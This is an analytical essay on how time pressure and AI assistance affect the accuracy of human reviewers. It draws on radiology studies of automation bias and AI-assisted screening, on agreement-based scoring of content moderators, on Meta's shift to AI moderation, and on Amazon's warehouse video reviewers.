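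Follow-up scans give only limited evidence of whether the first scans were read correctly. Of 35,896 patients, 1,375 had another scan within 30 days. Where the radiologist had rejected a clot the AI flagged on the first scan, radiologist and AI agreed that there was a clot on 30.8% of the second scans and that there was none on 65.4%. Judging by the percentages, this group had about 26 patients. A clot can also form or dissolve between scans, so the second may not show what was there at the first.

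Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues recorded how often each radiologist moved the cursor over the AI's preview image before signing, and found wide differences. Radiologists who did this for about 8% of alerts and those who did it for about 45% both agreed with 81% of the AI's positives, so scoring by agreement would rate the two groups equally. Agreement peaked at 91% among radiologists in between. The researchers suggest that the least active group bypassed the AI, while the most active group examined its evidence and found reasons to reject it.

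The study has attracted interest partly for its workload figures. The average number of scans per radiologist per month rose from 5.3 to 10.4, while the time from order to diagnosis stayed at about 3.6 hours and mortality hardly changed. The researchers suggest that AI improved the workflow without endangering patients. But the scan counts cover only one type of scan, a small part of most radiologists' work, so they are weak evidence of a change in total workload. The 3.6 hours include waiting for the scan and in the queue, so radiologists could halve the time they spend looking at images without changing that average much.

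Mortality is too insensitive a measure to show whether hurried radiologists miss more clots. According to the paper, the death rate from pulmonary embolism is above 30% without treatment and below 10% with it. About a tenth of the scans show a clot, so if radiologists in a hurry began to miss one clot in ten, they would miss one per 100 scans. That would add roughly 0.2 percentage points to a 30-day death rate of 5%. With about 42,000 patients in each period, chance alone could move the difference by 0.3 points in either direction. The mix of patients also changed, with the share of scans from emergency departments rising from 56% to 75%.

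### What happens when radiologists hurry

The most direct evidence on speed comes from a small pilot study published in 2015, which did not involve AI. Five fully qualified radiologists each reported 12 CT scans of the abdomen and pelvis at their normal speed, and another 12 of similar difficulty at twice that speed. Four of the five made more major misses at the faster speed, and the group's total rose from 6 in 60 cases to 16 in 60 (p = 0.032). At double speed, they would report 120 cases in the time 60 normally took, with major misses in about 32 of them.

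*High-volume shifts associated with increased discrepancy rates among radiology residents*, an article in Radiology Business, describes an analysis of more than 500 ordinary weekend shifts at one hospital, led by Benjamin Wildman-Tobriner of Duke University. Residents (doctors in specialist training) read more than 4,500 scans of the abdomen, pelvis and sometimes chest. For each scan, the researchers counted the CT scans read in the half hour before and after it. Significant or urgent errors were more likely in busy hours, and the odds of a miss were nearly three times higher on high-volume shifts. Busy shifts may also bring sicker patients with more to find, which would inflate the figure. The hospital changed its rota and hired a coordinator to take phone calls at peak times.

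According to Allegretto, in *Could radiologist work overload cause diagnostic errors?*, a Dutch team led by Ömer Kasalak started from the errors instead, collecting 49 CT reports that had corrections added later. The team measured workload in relative value units, which give more weight to more demanding examinations, and compared each day's workload with that radiologist's average. On days with an error, radiologists had done 21% more work than usual. Errors did not become more common towards the end of the day.

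The 21% probably overstates the effect of hurrying, because a busy day contains more scans and so more chances to make a mistake. If a radiologist spent half their days at 50% of their normal workload and half at 150%, with the same error rate per scan, three quarters of the errors would fall on the busy days, and the average workload on the day of an error would be 125% of normal. Real workloads may vary less, so speed or fatigue could explain part of the increase, but the study cannot show how much.

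### The case against a workload limit

Any daily cap for radiologists based on these findings would arguably be arbitrary. The pilot study compared only two speeds, so it does not show at what speed between them accuracy begins to fall. In the Dutch study, 15 of the 49 errors happened on days when the radiologist had done less than usual, and a cap would have prevented none of those. A single cap would also have to cover both chest X-rays and CT scans with hundreds of images, and radiologists who work at different speeds. Without more staff, a cap would lengthen the queue, and some patients would come to harm while they waited.

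This is a good argument against copying the slide limit, which applies to one task and one kind of specimen. It is a weaker argument for setting no limit on pace, because reading at twice the normal speed may be unsafe even if the precise threshold is unknown. Kasalak's team advised radiologists to be careful when their caseload exceeds their own normal output, which requires no universal number. But this personal norm is also flawed, because it rises if a department makes everyone work faster for long enough.

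### When the AI overlooks a cancer

A radiologist in a hurry has good reason to welcome an all-clear from the AI. In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when the AI is wrong. Ten readers from the British breast screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, examined 60 mammograms (X-rays of the breast) while a camera tracked their eyes. Six weeks later they read the same cases with a commercial AI system that marked suspicious areas. The researchers deliberately included many cases that the AI got wrong, including 14 missed cancers and 14 false alarms.

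For the 14 cancers that the AI missed, the experienced readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% without the AI to 39% with it. Oddly, they also correctly cleared more of the women for whom the AI raised a false alarm, 39% compared with 21% without it. They therefore recalled fewer women in both groups when they used the AI. This looks more like a general shift towards answering "normal" than obedience to each mark, but everyone read without AI first, so practice or memory could have played a part.

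In the eye-tracking data, readers made 0.44 fixations per second on the missed cancers with the AI and 0.47 without it. This 6% drop seems too small to account for losing almost half of the detections, although in Pesapane's *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*, a breast radiologist takes it as the mechanism behind the fall in sensitivity. Readers may have looked at the cancer and dismissed it because the AI had not marked it.

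Pace may still matter, since marks take time to examine. Readers spent a median of 25 seconds on cases without marks and 34 seconds on those with four or more, according to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*. According to Hall's *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (2026), the researchers acknowledged that they had tested only one company's software, included few cases that the AI had correctly cleared, and used readers with little experience of working with AI.

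Experience reduces automation bias, but it seems to offer little protection against a false all-clear. *Human–AI interaction and collaboration in radiology* describes an earlier experiment in which trainees' accuracy fell from about 80% when the AI was right to 20% when it was wrong. But when the AI wrongly downgraded a finding that the reader had got right, readers at every level of experience were equally likely to accept the change.

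How much this harms a screening programme depends on how often the AI misses a cancer. In the test set it missed 14 of 40, which is far more than a hospital would accept. If it missed 10%, a fall of 32 percentage points in detection of those cancers would reduce overall sensitivity by 3.2 points. The AI would more than make up for this if it raised detection of the other 90% by at least 3.6 points, which is plausible. In *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (2025), radiologists detected breast cancer more accurately with AI, while spending more time on suspicious areas and less on the rest of the breast. Spending less time on the rest of the breast is efficient when the AI marks the right place, but dangerous if it has missed a cancer there.

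Other evidence suggests that radiologists trust AI too little. Agarwal and co-authors asked 227 radiologists to assess chest X-rays in an experiment. According to a summary by Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues, the radiologists gave the AI's predictions less weight than they deserved, which researchers call automation neglect. This is a serious objection to the idea that experts simply follow the machine, and it is consistent with radiologists rejecting 30% of clot findings in the first year.

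It does not contradict the mammography result, however. A doctor who gives the AI half the weight it deserves will still be swayed by its errors, and will gain less than they should when it is right. The X-ray experiment also examined how radiologists estimated probabilities, whereas a screening reader must decide whether to recall a woman, usually within a minute or so.

### Scans that the AI marked normal

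Two large studies show what happens in routine screening, where cancers are rare. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) describes PRAIM, a study of 461,818 women in Germany. Two radiologists read each mammogram, and they could choose for every examination whether to use a viewer with AI. Vara made the viewer, and some of its staff took part in the study.

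The viewer tagged more than half of the scans as normal and offered a separate list of them so that radiologists could read them quickly. The median reading time was 16 seconds for scans tagged normal and 30 seconds for untagged scans. The means were 39 and 67 seconds. Scans tagged normal are probably easier to read, so some of the difference would exist without the tag. Eisemann and colleagues could not measure reading times in the group without AI, so the effect of the tag itself is unknown.

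Among women whose scans the AI considered normal, radiologists found 20 cancers in 154,891 when at least one of the two radiologists used the AI viewer, and 25 in 107,164 when neither did. At the second rate, they would have found about 36 cancers in the AI group, 16 more than they did. That gap would be worrying if it meant that radiologists were deferring to the AI, but it is only just large enough to be unlikely by chance. The scans also weren't assigned to viewers at random, so a radiologist who noticed something odd could have switched to the ordinary viewer, which had better zoom functions for difficult cases.

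The recall figures also suggest that radiologists were willing to disagree with the AI rather than rubber-stamp its tags. Those with the AI viewer recalled 1.2% of the women whose scans it had tagged normal, slightly more than the 1.1% in the other group. Yet they found fewer cancers among the women they recalled, one for every 95 compared with one for every 46. Either they were suspicious of the wrong scans or there were fewer cancers to find.

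The AI also flagged cancers that the radiologists had overlooked. If a radiologist judged a scan normal but the software rated it highly suspicious, a "safety net" alert prompted them to look again. This happened 2,233 times. Radiologists changed their minds in 1,077 of these cases, and 204 of those women had cancer. Overall, after adjustment for how radiologists had chosen their scans, the cancer detection rate was 17.6% higher with the AI. Even if the shortfall among the normal scans was real, the safety net found many more cancers than were missed because of the tag.

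Checking these scans takes radiologists a lot of time and finds very few cancers. At an average of 39 seconds each, reading all 154,891 once takes about 1,680 hours, or 84 hours for each of the 20 cancers, and a second reader adds to that. Eisemann and colleagues calculated that if nobody had read the scans tagged normal, detection would still have been 16.7% higher than without AI, and recalls 15% lower. But the detection figure includes only the cancers that somebody found. The catch rate also depends on cancers that both the AI and the radiologists missed, which are found only when a woman develops symptoms or attends her next screening.

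MASAI, a randomised trial in southwest Sweden, assigned 105,934 women either to the usual reading by two radiologists or to a procedure in which AI gave each scan a risk score from 1 to 10. Scans scoring 10 went to two radiologists, and the rest went to one. Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025), in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening*, report that the AI group had 44.2% fewer readings and 338 cancers detected, compared with 262 in the other group. The false-positive rate was about the same.

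Reducing the number of readings does not necessarily make each one faster. In *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading in the Mammography Screening*, the trial's earlier safety analysis, Lång, Josefsson and colleagues did not measure the time saved but assumed 50 readings an hour, or 72 seconds each. Radiologists found six cancers among the 30,464 women with scores from 1 to 7, or about one for every 100 hours of reading at that speed. They found 208 among the 2,875 women with a score of 10.

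The final results concern interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screening rounds or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women screened with AI and 1.76 per 1,000 screened without it. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026) presents this as a 12% reduction, but the confidence interval runs from 35% fewer to 18% more. The trial showed that the AI procedure was not substantially worse, but did not prove that it prevents interval cancers.

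Sensitivity rose from 73.8% to 80.5%, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. Part of this increase may come from cancers that would never have caused symptoms or harm. Screening found 76 more cancers in the AI group, but only 11 fewer appeared in the following two years. Some of the other 65 would probably have appeared after that, and finding them early may save lives. The trial gives good evidence that one radiologist with AI can replace two without it for most women, but the size of the benefit is still uncertain.

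The Swedish radiologists were told to recall every woman whose scan the AI placed in the riskiest 1% or so, unless the finding was an obvious false alarm. They recalled only 38.9% of these women, which is evidence that they judged the alarms independently. Hernström and colleagues credit this filtering with keeping false positives low. For all-clears, the equivalent evidence would be the number of interval cancers among women with low scores, compared with how many of those cancers experts could see on the original scan.

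### Reading before the AI answers

The simplest proposed remedy is to make radiologists form an opinion before they see the AI's answer. Pesapane says this takes the fewest resources of any available protection against anchoring on someone else's conclusion. Experiments on computer-aided detection, in which software marks suspicious places on a mammogram, give the remedy some support. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* compared marks that appeared immediately, marks that people could choose to see, and marks that always appeared after a first search. People missed the fewest cancers when they searched first, and they raised no more false alarms. The results did not support an earlier objection that people would search carelessly if they knew help was coming.

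However, when the software had marked the cancer correctly, people who searched first missed 11% of cancers, compared with 6% for those who saw the marks immediately. Perhaps the people who searched first had already made up their minds. This drawback matters more as AI improves, because correct marks become more common and misleading ones rarer.

Searching a scan before seeing the AI's marks is not automatically safer when the AI is very good. Suppose that searching first lowers sensitivity by 5 percentage points on cancers that the AI marks, and restores all of the 32 points that Taib and colleagues found readers lost on cancers that it misses. The gains and losses would cancel out if the AI marked about 86% of cancers. Above that, readers would find more cancers if they saw the marks immediately. This rough calculation combines figures from different experiments, so the threshold itself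 means little.

The large screening studies used only part of this remedy. In PRAIM, the safety net stayed hidden until the radiologist had decided, but the "normal" tag was visible in the worklist from the start. In MASAI, radiologists first read the scan without the AI's marks, but they could already see its risk score. Lång and colleagues wanted the score to make radiologists more suspicious of high-risk scans and less suspicious of low-risk ones, and so to "take advantage of the bias introduced by AI". In signal detection terms, the score shifts the reader's criterion in line with how common cancer is in each group. This is sensible when the score is right, but it makes a cancer with a low score harder to catch.

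Hiding the score would make the first reading independent, but radiologists could no longer use it to hurry through easy scans. A second look also takes time, as Michael Bernstein, a psychologist who studies radiologists' use of AI, acknowledges in AJMC's *AI, Radiology Workflow, and Liability* (2026). His team found that mock jurors were more likely to side with a patient whose disease was missed if the radiologist had read the scan only once, with the AI's answer already visible. A hospital may therefore have a legal reason to pay for the extra time, even if its productivity targets discourage it.

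Seeing the AI's answer too early could harm trainees most. When triage software puts an urgent scan at the top of the list with an alert, trainees never get to search it unaided, as *Human–AI interaction and collaboration in radiology* points out, so they may not learn to notice when the AI is wrong. Teachers could hide the alert until the trainee has recorded a first opinion. Doing the same for qualified radiologists, at least on a sample of scans, would help to answer the question that the pulmonary embolism study left open. Comparing the opinions they record before and after seeing the alert with the correct diagnosis would show how often the AI turned a right answer into a wrong one, and how often it did the reverse.

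## Content moderation: seconds per post and scores for agreement

Content moderators decide whether posts break a platform's rules. Their decisions are seldom tested against independent evidence, whereas later scans and biopsies often show whether a radiologist was right. In practice, a moderator's decision counts as correct if an auditor or a piece of software agrees with it. Moderators' pay can depend on that agreement, so they can lose money for a correct decision if the auditor or software disagrees.

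### From flag to score

Suppose a woman in Ghent complains on Facebook about a neighbour's racism. She writes in the local dialect and quotes the slur the neighbour used, and we can assume the rules allow her to quote it. Software examines the post first. Meta's *Digital Services Act Transparency Report for Facebook* (2025), published under the EU's law on online platforms (the DSA), describes how. One program looks for copies of material that Meta has already found to break its rules, and usually removes them. An AI classifier, which estimates whether a post breaks a rule, can also catch new material. It may leave the post alone, show it to fewer people, remove it or send it to a person.

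Posts that the software sends for human review join a queue with posts that users have reported. Software ranks the posts by how serious the suspected violation is, how fast each one is spreading and how likely it is to break a rule. A reported post that 40 people have seen will wait behind a viral terrorist video. Platforms can lengthen or shorten the queue by changing how likely a violation must be before the software sends a post for review, according to *Metrics for Content Moderation*, a guide from the Trust & Safety Professional Association (TSPA).

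When the moderator opens the post, the screen may highlight the slur and explain what it means. This saves time, but it may draw the moderator's attention away from the rest of the sentence. The moderator then decides, and the software records the handling time.

A colleague, a subject expert or a dedicated auditor then re-checks some of the decisions. TSPA lists four kinds of error they look for: removing an allowed post, leaving up a forbidden one, selecting the wrong option and technical mistakes. The error rate is the share of decisions they mark as wrong. If the auditor does not know the Ghent dialect and sees only a slur, the moderator's correct decision to keep the post counts as an error.

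### Who sets the pace

Platforms hire many of their moderators through outsourcing companies such as Accenture, Telus Digital and Teleperformance. The contractor employs the moderators, but the platform largely decides their training, rules, software and performance metrics, according to UNI Global Union's *The People Behind the Screens*. UNI campaigns for moderators, so it has an interest in holding the platforms responsible. TSPA's guide, written for the industry, is consistent with this account. According to the guide, time targets usually take the form of service level agreements, which define how long a task should take or the longest acceptable delay.

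Software then applies the targets to individuals. AlgorithmWatch's *How Algorithmic Systems Govern Kenya's Content Moderators* (2026) describes how contractors in Kenya track each moderator's tasks per hour, decision speed, idle time, attendance and accuracy. They use the results to assign shifts and bonuses, decide whose contracts to renew and discipline people. Some of Amazon's video reviewers and people who rate chatbots' answers also work under timers.

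Setting a target for handling time is also a decision about staffing. A platform that wants reviewers to spend longer on each post must pay for extra staff, let posts wait longer or send fewer of them to a person. Harmful posts spread while they wait, so delays also hurt users.

TSPA recommends some harmless ways to save time, such as keyboard shortcuts, well-spaced buttons and fewer steps in each decision. It also suggests guidelines on how much of a long video to watch, which is riskier because moderators cannot catch a violation in the part they skip.

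### What moderators say about speed

Besides picking the easy posts first, the moderators in India were more likely to use tools that remove flagged words or phrases, according to the University of Queensland, because this was quicker than judging the post themselves. Such a tool would delete the complaint from Ghent. The researchers' article, republished by the website NRI Affairs, quotes a 28-year-old who reviewed audio for an Indian platform and would "never recommend de-ranking content as it would take time".

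UNI surveyed 206 moderators and interviewed more than 40 in six countries. A moderator in Tunisia said the daily video target had more than doubled in a year, and that people watched at double or triple speed to keep up. At one site, moderators had to watch two streams at once. Many interviewees said productivity bonuses made up as much as half of their pay.

Moderators under this pressure also give up protections meant for them. Some platforms let them blur disturbing images, but the moderators UNI spoke to often left the blurring off because it hid details they needed to label the images, and their performance figures fell when they used it. The technologists in Indianapolis similarly stopped looking outside the imager's fields when they had to speed up.

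AlgorithmWatch gathered its Kenyan accounts through direct contact with workers and a survey circulated in encrypted chat groups. One former moderator, whom the article calls Vivian, said that even disagreeing with an automated quality assessment could affect bonuses, shifts and job security. Another, Lawrence, said that targets for speed and accuracy rose together. The article does not give the number of respondents, and people with grievances may have been more willing to answer.

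The Bureau of Investigative Journalism (TBIJ) spoke to around 100 moderators and other safety workers in 12 countries. In TBIJ's *My two years reporting on Big Tech's hidden scandal* (2025), the reporter Niamh McIntyre writes that many considered their targets attainable while others found them unsustainable, with opinions differing greatly between companies and teams. Bonuses made up at most a quarter of these workers' total pay, compared with up to half in UNI's interviews, but several people had lost their jobs for missing targets.

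None of these investigations measured a catch rate. The interviews are good evidence of the shortcuts people take and what they fear, but much weaker evidence of how many bad decisions result.

### Scoring moderators by agreement

A moderator with a bonus at stake has to consider how the auditor will judge a post as well as whether it breaks the rules. Suppose the moderator who opens the post from Ghent knows the dialect and is 90% sure that the rules allow the post, but thinks there is a 70% chance that the auditor will notice only the slur and want it removed. Keeping the post then gives a 30% chance of agreement and removing it gives 70%, however sure the moderator is that the rules allow it.

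Over a whole set of decisions, the effect can reverse the ranking of two moderators. In the invented example below, an automated check scores 1,000 decisions to keep or remove a post, and is itself right in 940 cases. One moderator judges each post carefully, while the other has learned to predict the check perfectly and always gives the answer it would give.

| Illustrative 1,000 posts | Careful moderator | Moderator who copies the check |
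|---|---|---|
| Right answers where the check is right (940 posts) | 930 | 940 |
| Right answers where the check is wrong (60 posts) | 45 | 0 |
| True accuracy | 97.5% | 94.0% |
| Agreement score | 94.5% | 100% |
| Result against a 95% target | Fails | Passes |

The careful moderator agrees with the check on the 930 posts that both get right and the 15 that both get wrong. The 45 posts that only the moderator gets right count as errors. The moderator needs five more matches to reach 95%, and can get them by giving the wrong answer on five of those 45 posts. A moderator who made no mistakes would score 94% and also fail.

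A small audit sample makes scores depend partly on luck. If a moderator would agree with the auditor on 96% of all posts, and the auditor checks 50 of them a month, the moderator's score will fall below 95% about one month in three. Moderators who know this have a reason to aim well above the target, and so to give up more of their justified disagreements.

Agreement scoring has a reasonable defence. Platforms want similar posts to be treated alike whoever reviews them, which is impossible if moderators replace the rulebook with their own opinions. When a dispute is about what a rule means, the platform's auditor may have the authority to settle it, because the platform wrote the rule. But the auditor has no such authority over facts, such as what a sentence means in the Ghent dialect. TSPA measures consistency, meaning how often people who review the same post reach different decisions,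 separately from the error rate, and moderators who all make the same mistake would still count as perfectly consistent.

The defence also assumes that the standard is stable and that the posts are about equally hard. A Colombian moderator told UNI that the quality standard changed every month. When posts vary in difficulty, scoring them all the same way penalises the moderators who get the harder ones. Aman, a moderator from Tigray whom AlgorithmWatch interviewed, had to judge many posts about the war in his home region, and it was hard to tell hate speech from news reporting in them. The system required instant yes-or-no decisions, and the ambiguous posts lowered reviewers' ratings and bonuses.

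Some employers add a further penalty. Moderators told UNI that after an error they had to rewatch the same disturbing material, several times if necessary, until they gave the correct answer. The employer meant this as training, but it also gives moderators a strong reason to guess, on the first viewing, which answer the auditor wants.

Planted test items can avoid these problems if people who know the language and context have decided the answers in advance, without a time limit. The items need to include posts like the one from Ghent, where the obvious answer is wrong.

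### Moderators who ignore the AI

Quotas do not always make people defer to the machine. The Star's *AI is replacing online moderators, but it's bad at the job* reports Bloomberg's 2025 interviews with 13 professional moderators, 12 of whom said their AI tools made the work harder. Zhanerke Kadenova, who works for a contractor in Kazakhstan, estimated that the AI's suggestions were wrong about 80% of the time. "We don't even look at them," she said. Kevin, a pseudonymous reviewer of African TikTok videos, put the failure rate at up to 70%. In one video, the AI pointed to a car's low fuel gauge instead of the speedometer, which read 200 kilometres per hour.

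This is evidence against the idea that hurried reviewers just approve what they see, but it comes from a small group that Bloomberg did not choose at random, and the percentages are personal estimates. They also don't measure the AI's accuracy across a whole platform. Software removes much of the obvious material without human review, so the posts that reach moderators are likely to be harder than average. An AI could be wrong about most of the posts it passes to Kevin even if it is right about nearly everything it handles alone.

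Time pressure may explain both why some moderators ignore the AI and why others defer to it. A moderator in a hurry saves time by not reading suggestions that are usually wrong, or by not checking suggestions that are usually right. The moderators in India who relied on word-removal tools and the one in Kazakhstan who ignored suggestions were all doing what was quickest. If this explanation is right, moderators will defer more as the AI improves.

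Whether moderators lose points for ignoring a bad suggestion also depends on who or what scores them. A human auditor who also ignores the suggestion won't mark them down, but an automated check can, as Vivian described.

Even moderators who resist the AI lose time to its mistakes. Kevin corrects its labels, which takes time from more urgent problems, and he believes his corrections are training his replacement. Michael Nkoko, a former moderator at a Meta contractor, had to handle appeals against AI removals that "just didn't make sense" while still meeting his daily quota. Meta replied that mistakes were a small portion of the content it removed. TikTok said AI could support moderators' well-being, and that moderators now removed 60% fewer shocking or graphic videos because its technology handled more of them.

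### What appeals reveal about errors

EU law lets users challenge a platform's decision, and these appeals produce far more data than any set of interviews. According to the European Commission, platforms have reversed 30% of the 165 million decisions that users appealed internally since the DSA took effect, or about 50 million. In the blog post *DSA appeals*, Maynard uses the official reports to calculate a reversal rate of 39.1% for the second half of 2025 among the largest platforms that disclosed outcomes. Google Search received 17.8 million complaints in that period but disclosed no outcomes.

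Maynard calls the reversal rate the closest thing the law provides to an error rate that platforms assign themselves. But it is a poor estimate of the error rate for all decisions, because people are more likely to appeal if they think the platform was wrong. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) gives a global enforcement precision of about 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram at the end of June, so roughly 9% and 8% of its enforcement was mistaken. A 9% error rate is compatible with a 30% reversal rate if wrongly treated users appeal about four times as often as others and every appeal is decided correctly.

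The same kind of mistake looks much rarer when Meta divides it by everything on the platform, most of which nobody ever questioned. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) states that the company wrongly removed less than 0.1% of the content people produced. Neither figure includes harmful posts that Meta left up.

For those, the best evidence comes from outside the platforms. Appeals Centre Europe, whose *Transparency Report* came out in 2026, is an independent body that people in the EU can ask to review decisions by Facebook, Instagram, Pinterest, Threads, TikTok and YouTube. It reviewed more than 1,400 refusals to remove reported hate speech and overturned 70% of them, or roughly 1,000, as Courthouse News reports. The rate was 83% for TikTok, 74% for Instagram, 61% for Facebook and 58% for YouTube. The sample is far from random, because the people who brought these cases had already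 failed to persuade the platform and felt strongly enough to continue.

These reversal figures combine decisions by people and by software, so they cannot show which makes more mistakes. Even separate rates would be hard to compare, because people and software do different work. Of the 23.8 million ordinary posts and comments that Facebook removed in the EU in the first half of 2025, software removed 19.3 million, or 81%. That share varied widely from rule to rule.

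| Facebook removals in the EU, January to June 2025 | Total | Removed automatically |
|---|---|---|
| Spam | 10.9 million | 99% |
| Adult nudity and sexual activity | 2.9 million | 94% |
| Hateful conduct | 0.9 million | 49% |
| Bullying and harassment | 1.4 million | 15% |
| Violence and incitement | 0.7 million | 11% |

Software handles nearly all the spam, while people make most of the decisions about bullying and threats, which depend on context. If people's decisions were reversed more often than the software's, the difference could be entirely due to people reviewing harder posts. A fair comparison would give both the same random sample of posts and have experts judge the decisions without knowing whether a person or software made them.

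The DSA reports show how long users wait, but not how long a reviewer spends. Facebook took a median of 9.2 hours to act on notices of illegal content, all of which it reviews manually except duplicates. According to TSPA, most of a response time is usually spent in the queue, so a median of 9.2 hours is compatible with a 20-second review or a 20-minute one. Platforms have published their reports in a common format since early 2026, according to the European Commission's *Harmonised transparency reports under the DSA bring enhanced clarity* (2026). This should at least make the reports easier to compare.

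### Meta replaces contracted reviewers

Meta (2026) announced on 19 March that, over a few years, it would use more advanced AI to enforce its rules and rely less on outside contractors. It argued mainly that AI is better suited to repetitive reviews of graphic content and to areas where offenders keep changing tactics, such as scams and drug sales. The new systems work in languages spoken by 98% of people online, whereas the old ones covered about 80 languages.

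Meta supported this with early test results. The AI found 5,000 scam attempts a day that no review team had caught. It detected twice as much adult sexual solicitation as the review teams did, with over 60% fewer mistakes. It could also recognise an account takeover from a new location, a changed password and profile edits, which might each look harmless to a human reviewer. Moderators with 20 seconds per post would struggle to connect these signs, and few people would want them to keep watching graphic violence if software can review it equally well.

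Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) says that the company compares its AI's decisions with those of its most experienced reviewers and deploys the AI only when it consistently outperforms current methods. Bloomberg's report, published in The Star as *Meta to reduce role of outside content moderators in favour of AI* (2026), quoted part of this condition as if the systems had already met it.

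The comparison depends on how fast the humans have to work. An AI that outperforms moderators who have 20 seconds per post may do worse than the same moderators with a minute. Meta could reasonably answer that it would never pay for a minute per post, so the rushed moderator is the realistic alternative. In that case, the result justifies replacing rushed human review but does not show that people are worse at the task.

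People will continue to write the rules, train and evaluate the AI, and make the most complex and consequential decisions. Meta's examples are reports to law enforcement and appeals from users whose accounts it has disabled. Users can still appeal when Meta removes a single post, but the company does not promise that a person will decide those appeals. The woman in Ghent might lose her post and her appeal without anyone reading the post.

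Large language models had already replaced about half of all requests for human review at Meta, which planned to raise this to over 90% for some types of content by the end of 2026, according to a Financial Times report summarised in The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast*. Meta said that the models made 13% fewer errors than people and caught 10% more violations. These figures are relative, so if people made 100 errors on a set of posts, the models would make 87.

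heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (2026) reports that some employees complained that the models still removed or hid harmless posts, and that such a fast rollout had too little oversight. They also said Meta had too few measures of the models' performance, which the company denies. The sources told the Financial Times that the change would save billions of dollars and help pay for Meta's AI investments. Meta disputes that cost is the reason.

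The models learned partly from past decisions by human reviewers. If those reviewers removed borderline posts because it was quicker, or because they expected an auditor to want it, the models may have learned to do the same. A quota's effects would then continue after the job it applied to had ended. Nobody has published a test of whether this happens.

In April 2026 the Irish contractor Covalen announced that around 700 jobs in Dublin were at risk. Eurofound's *Covalen, Internal restructuring in Ireland* (2026) links this to Meta's reduced use of outside suppliers. The Journal counted 720 roles, of which more than 500 were in AI annotation (labelling data for AI systems). The rest included moderators, managers and quality analysts.

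Meta's latest figures do not show whether enforcement has improved. Meta estimates that the prevalence of nudity and sexual activity on Facebook, meaning its share of views or content, fell from 0.10–0.11% at the end of 2025 to 0.07–0.08% in the second quarter of 2026. Meta credits language models with closing gaps in enforcement, but it also announced in March that it would start using AI to help measure prevalence. Changes in measurement can shift the figure by this much. On Instagram, better training and workflows for the reviewers who label the samples had just raised the same measure from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11%. If the AI used for enforcement and the AI used for measurement miss the same posts, the statistics will not include those posts.

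## Amazon warehouses: video reviewers and shift managers

Human review should be easier to test in an Amazon warehouse than on a social network, because people can disagree about whether a post breaks a rule, but not about whether an item is on a particular shelf. When the warehouse camera system cannot determine where an item went, reviewers in India and Costa Rica watch the video and decide. In the warehouse, managers can cancel a warning when the software wrongly marks someone as slow or idle. Journalists and researchers have described both jobs in detail, but there is no public measure of how many errors either group catches.

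### Reviewing what the cameras cannot settle

Robots bring shelving units to workers called stowers, who load the units with incoming goods. Stowers used to register each item with a handheld scanner. In a newer system, known inside Amazon as Nike, cameras film the station and software works out where the item went. If the software cannot, a reviewer abroad watches the clip, decides whether the stower put the item away successfully and marks its place on the shelf.

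The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *The eyes of Amazon* (2022) draws on interviews with 33 current and former Amazon employees, 21 of them video reviewers. Reviewers handled up to 8,000 videos a day, each between two seconds and two minutes long. An on-screen timer timed them, and Amazon ranked them by their average time, which it calls takt time. In one ranking of 25 reviewers in India, the fastest averaged 5.7 seconds and the slowest 13, with the bottom four names in red. Reviewers who took too long could face retraining, discipline or dismissal. They also had to keep their accuracy between 95% and 99.5%, and one woman in Bengaluru failed her probation because she missed that target. Software logged any inactivity outside their breaks, which totaled about an hour and a half per shift.

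These figures cannot all describe the same task. At 5.7 seconds each, 8,000 videos would take 12.7 hours, longer than the 11-hour shifts reviewers worked at peak times. In seven and a half hours, the fastest person in the ranking would review about 4,700 videos and the slowest about 2,100. The people who reached 8,000 probably had shorter clips or simpler questions.

Amazon's spokesman, Steve Kelly, said the reporters had "selected a handful of anecdotes to paint a misleading picture" that did not represent most of the team. He said the reviewers' software encourages them to take short breaks. The reviewers did not all agree. One found the targets manageable but the work stressful and, above all, boring.

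For someone who reviews 8,000 videos a day, a 95% accuracy target allows 400 mistakes and a 99.5% target allows 40. The published accounts do not explain how Amazon decided which answers were right. If it compared reviewers with one another, the target had the weaknesses of agreement scoring.

A warehouse allows a better test, because someone can go and look at the shelf. Amazon already employs people to count stock and checks their work closely. Reuters' *Behind Amazon’s 13,000 Disciplinary Notices at New York Warehouse* (2022) describes the case of Gerald Bryson, who counted thousands of items by hand over three days in 2018. His manager wrote him up for 22 errors, including counting 19 products in a bin that held 20. Even if "thousands" means only 2,000, his error rate was about 1.1%. Since Amazon can find errors that small in a stock count, it could test its video reviewers the same way,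 by sending someone to inspect a random sample of the shelves they had judged.

The sample should include items that no reviewer saw. Amazon told the Bureau that its algorithm was 95% accurate and that the remaining cases needed manual checks. The software presumably refers the cases it scores with low confidence, since it cannot identify exactly which ones it gets wrong. Suppose it refers 50 items in every 1,000 and misclassifies about 10 of the other 950 with high confidence. A reviewer who answers all 50 correctly still catches none of those 10. Technologists who use the cervical imager have the same problem with abnormal cells outside the fields it selects.

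Reviewers may have no machine answer to defer to on the clips they do see. In that case, their errors are more likely to come from haste or tired eyes than from automation bias. The software also learns from their answers, so it may learn their mistakes.

If former employees are right, a hurried decision by a reviewer in Bengaluru could also contribute to a formal warning for a stower in California. A former supervisor in California said that the camera system produced many of the reports of stowing violations she dealt with, and that enough violations could lead to a formal warning. Two former reviewers said they could report stowers who broke the rules. Amazon denied using the system to correct people's stowing habits and said the cameras were only for inventory. Few stowers would know to question a reviewer's decision, as only one of the nine the Bureau of Investigative Journalism interviewed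 knew that footage of their station might go abroad.

### How the software measures a worker

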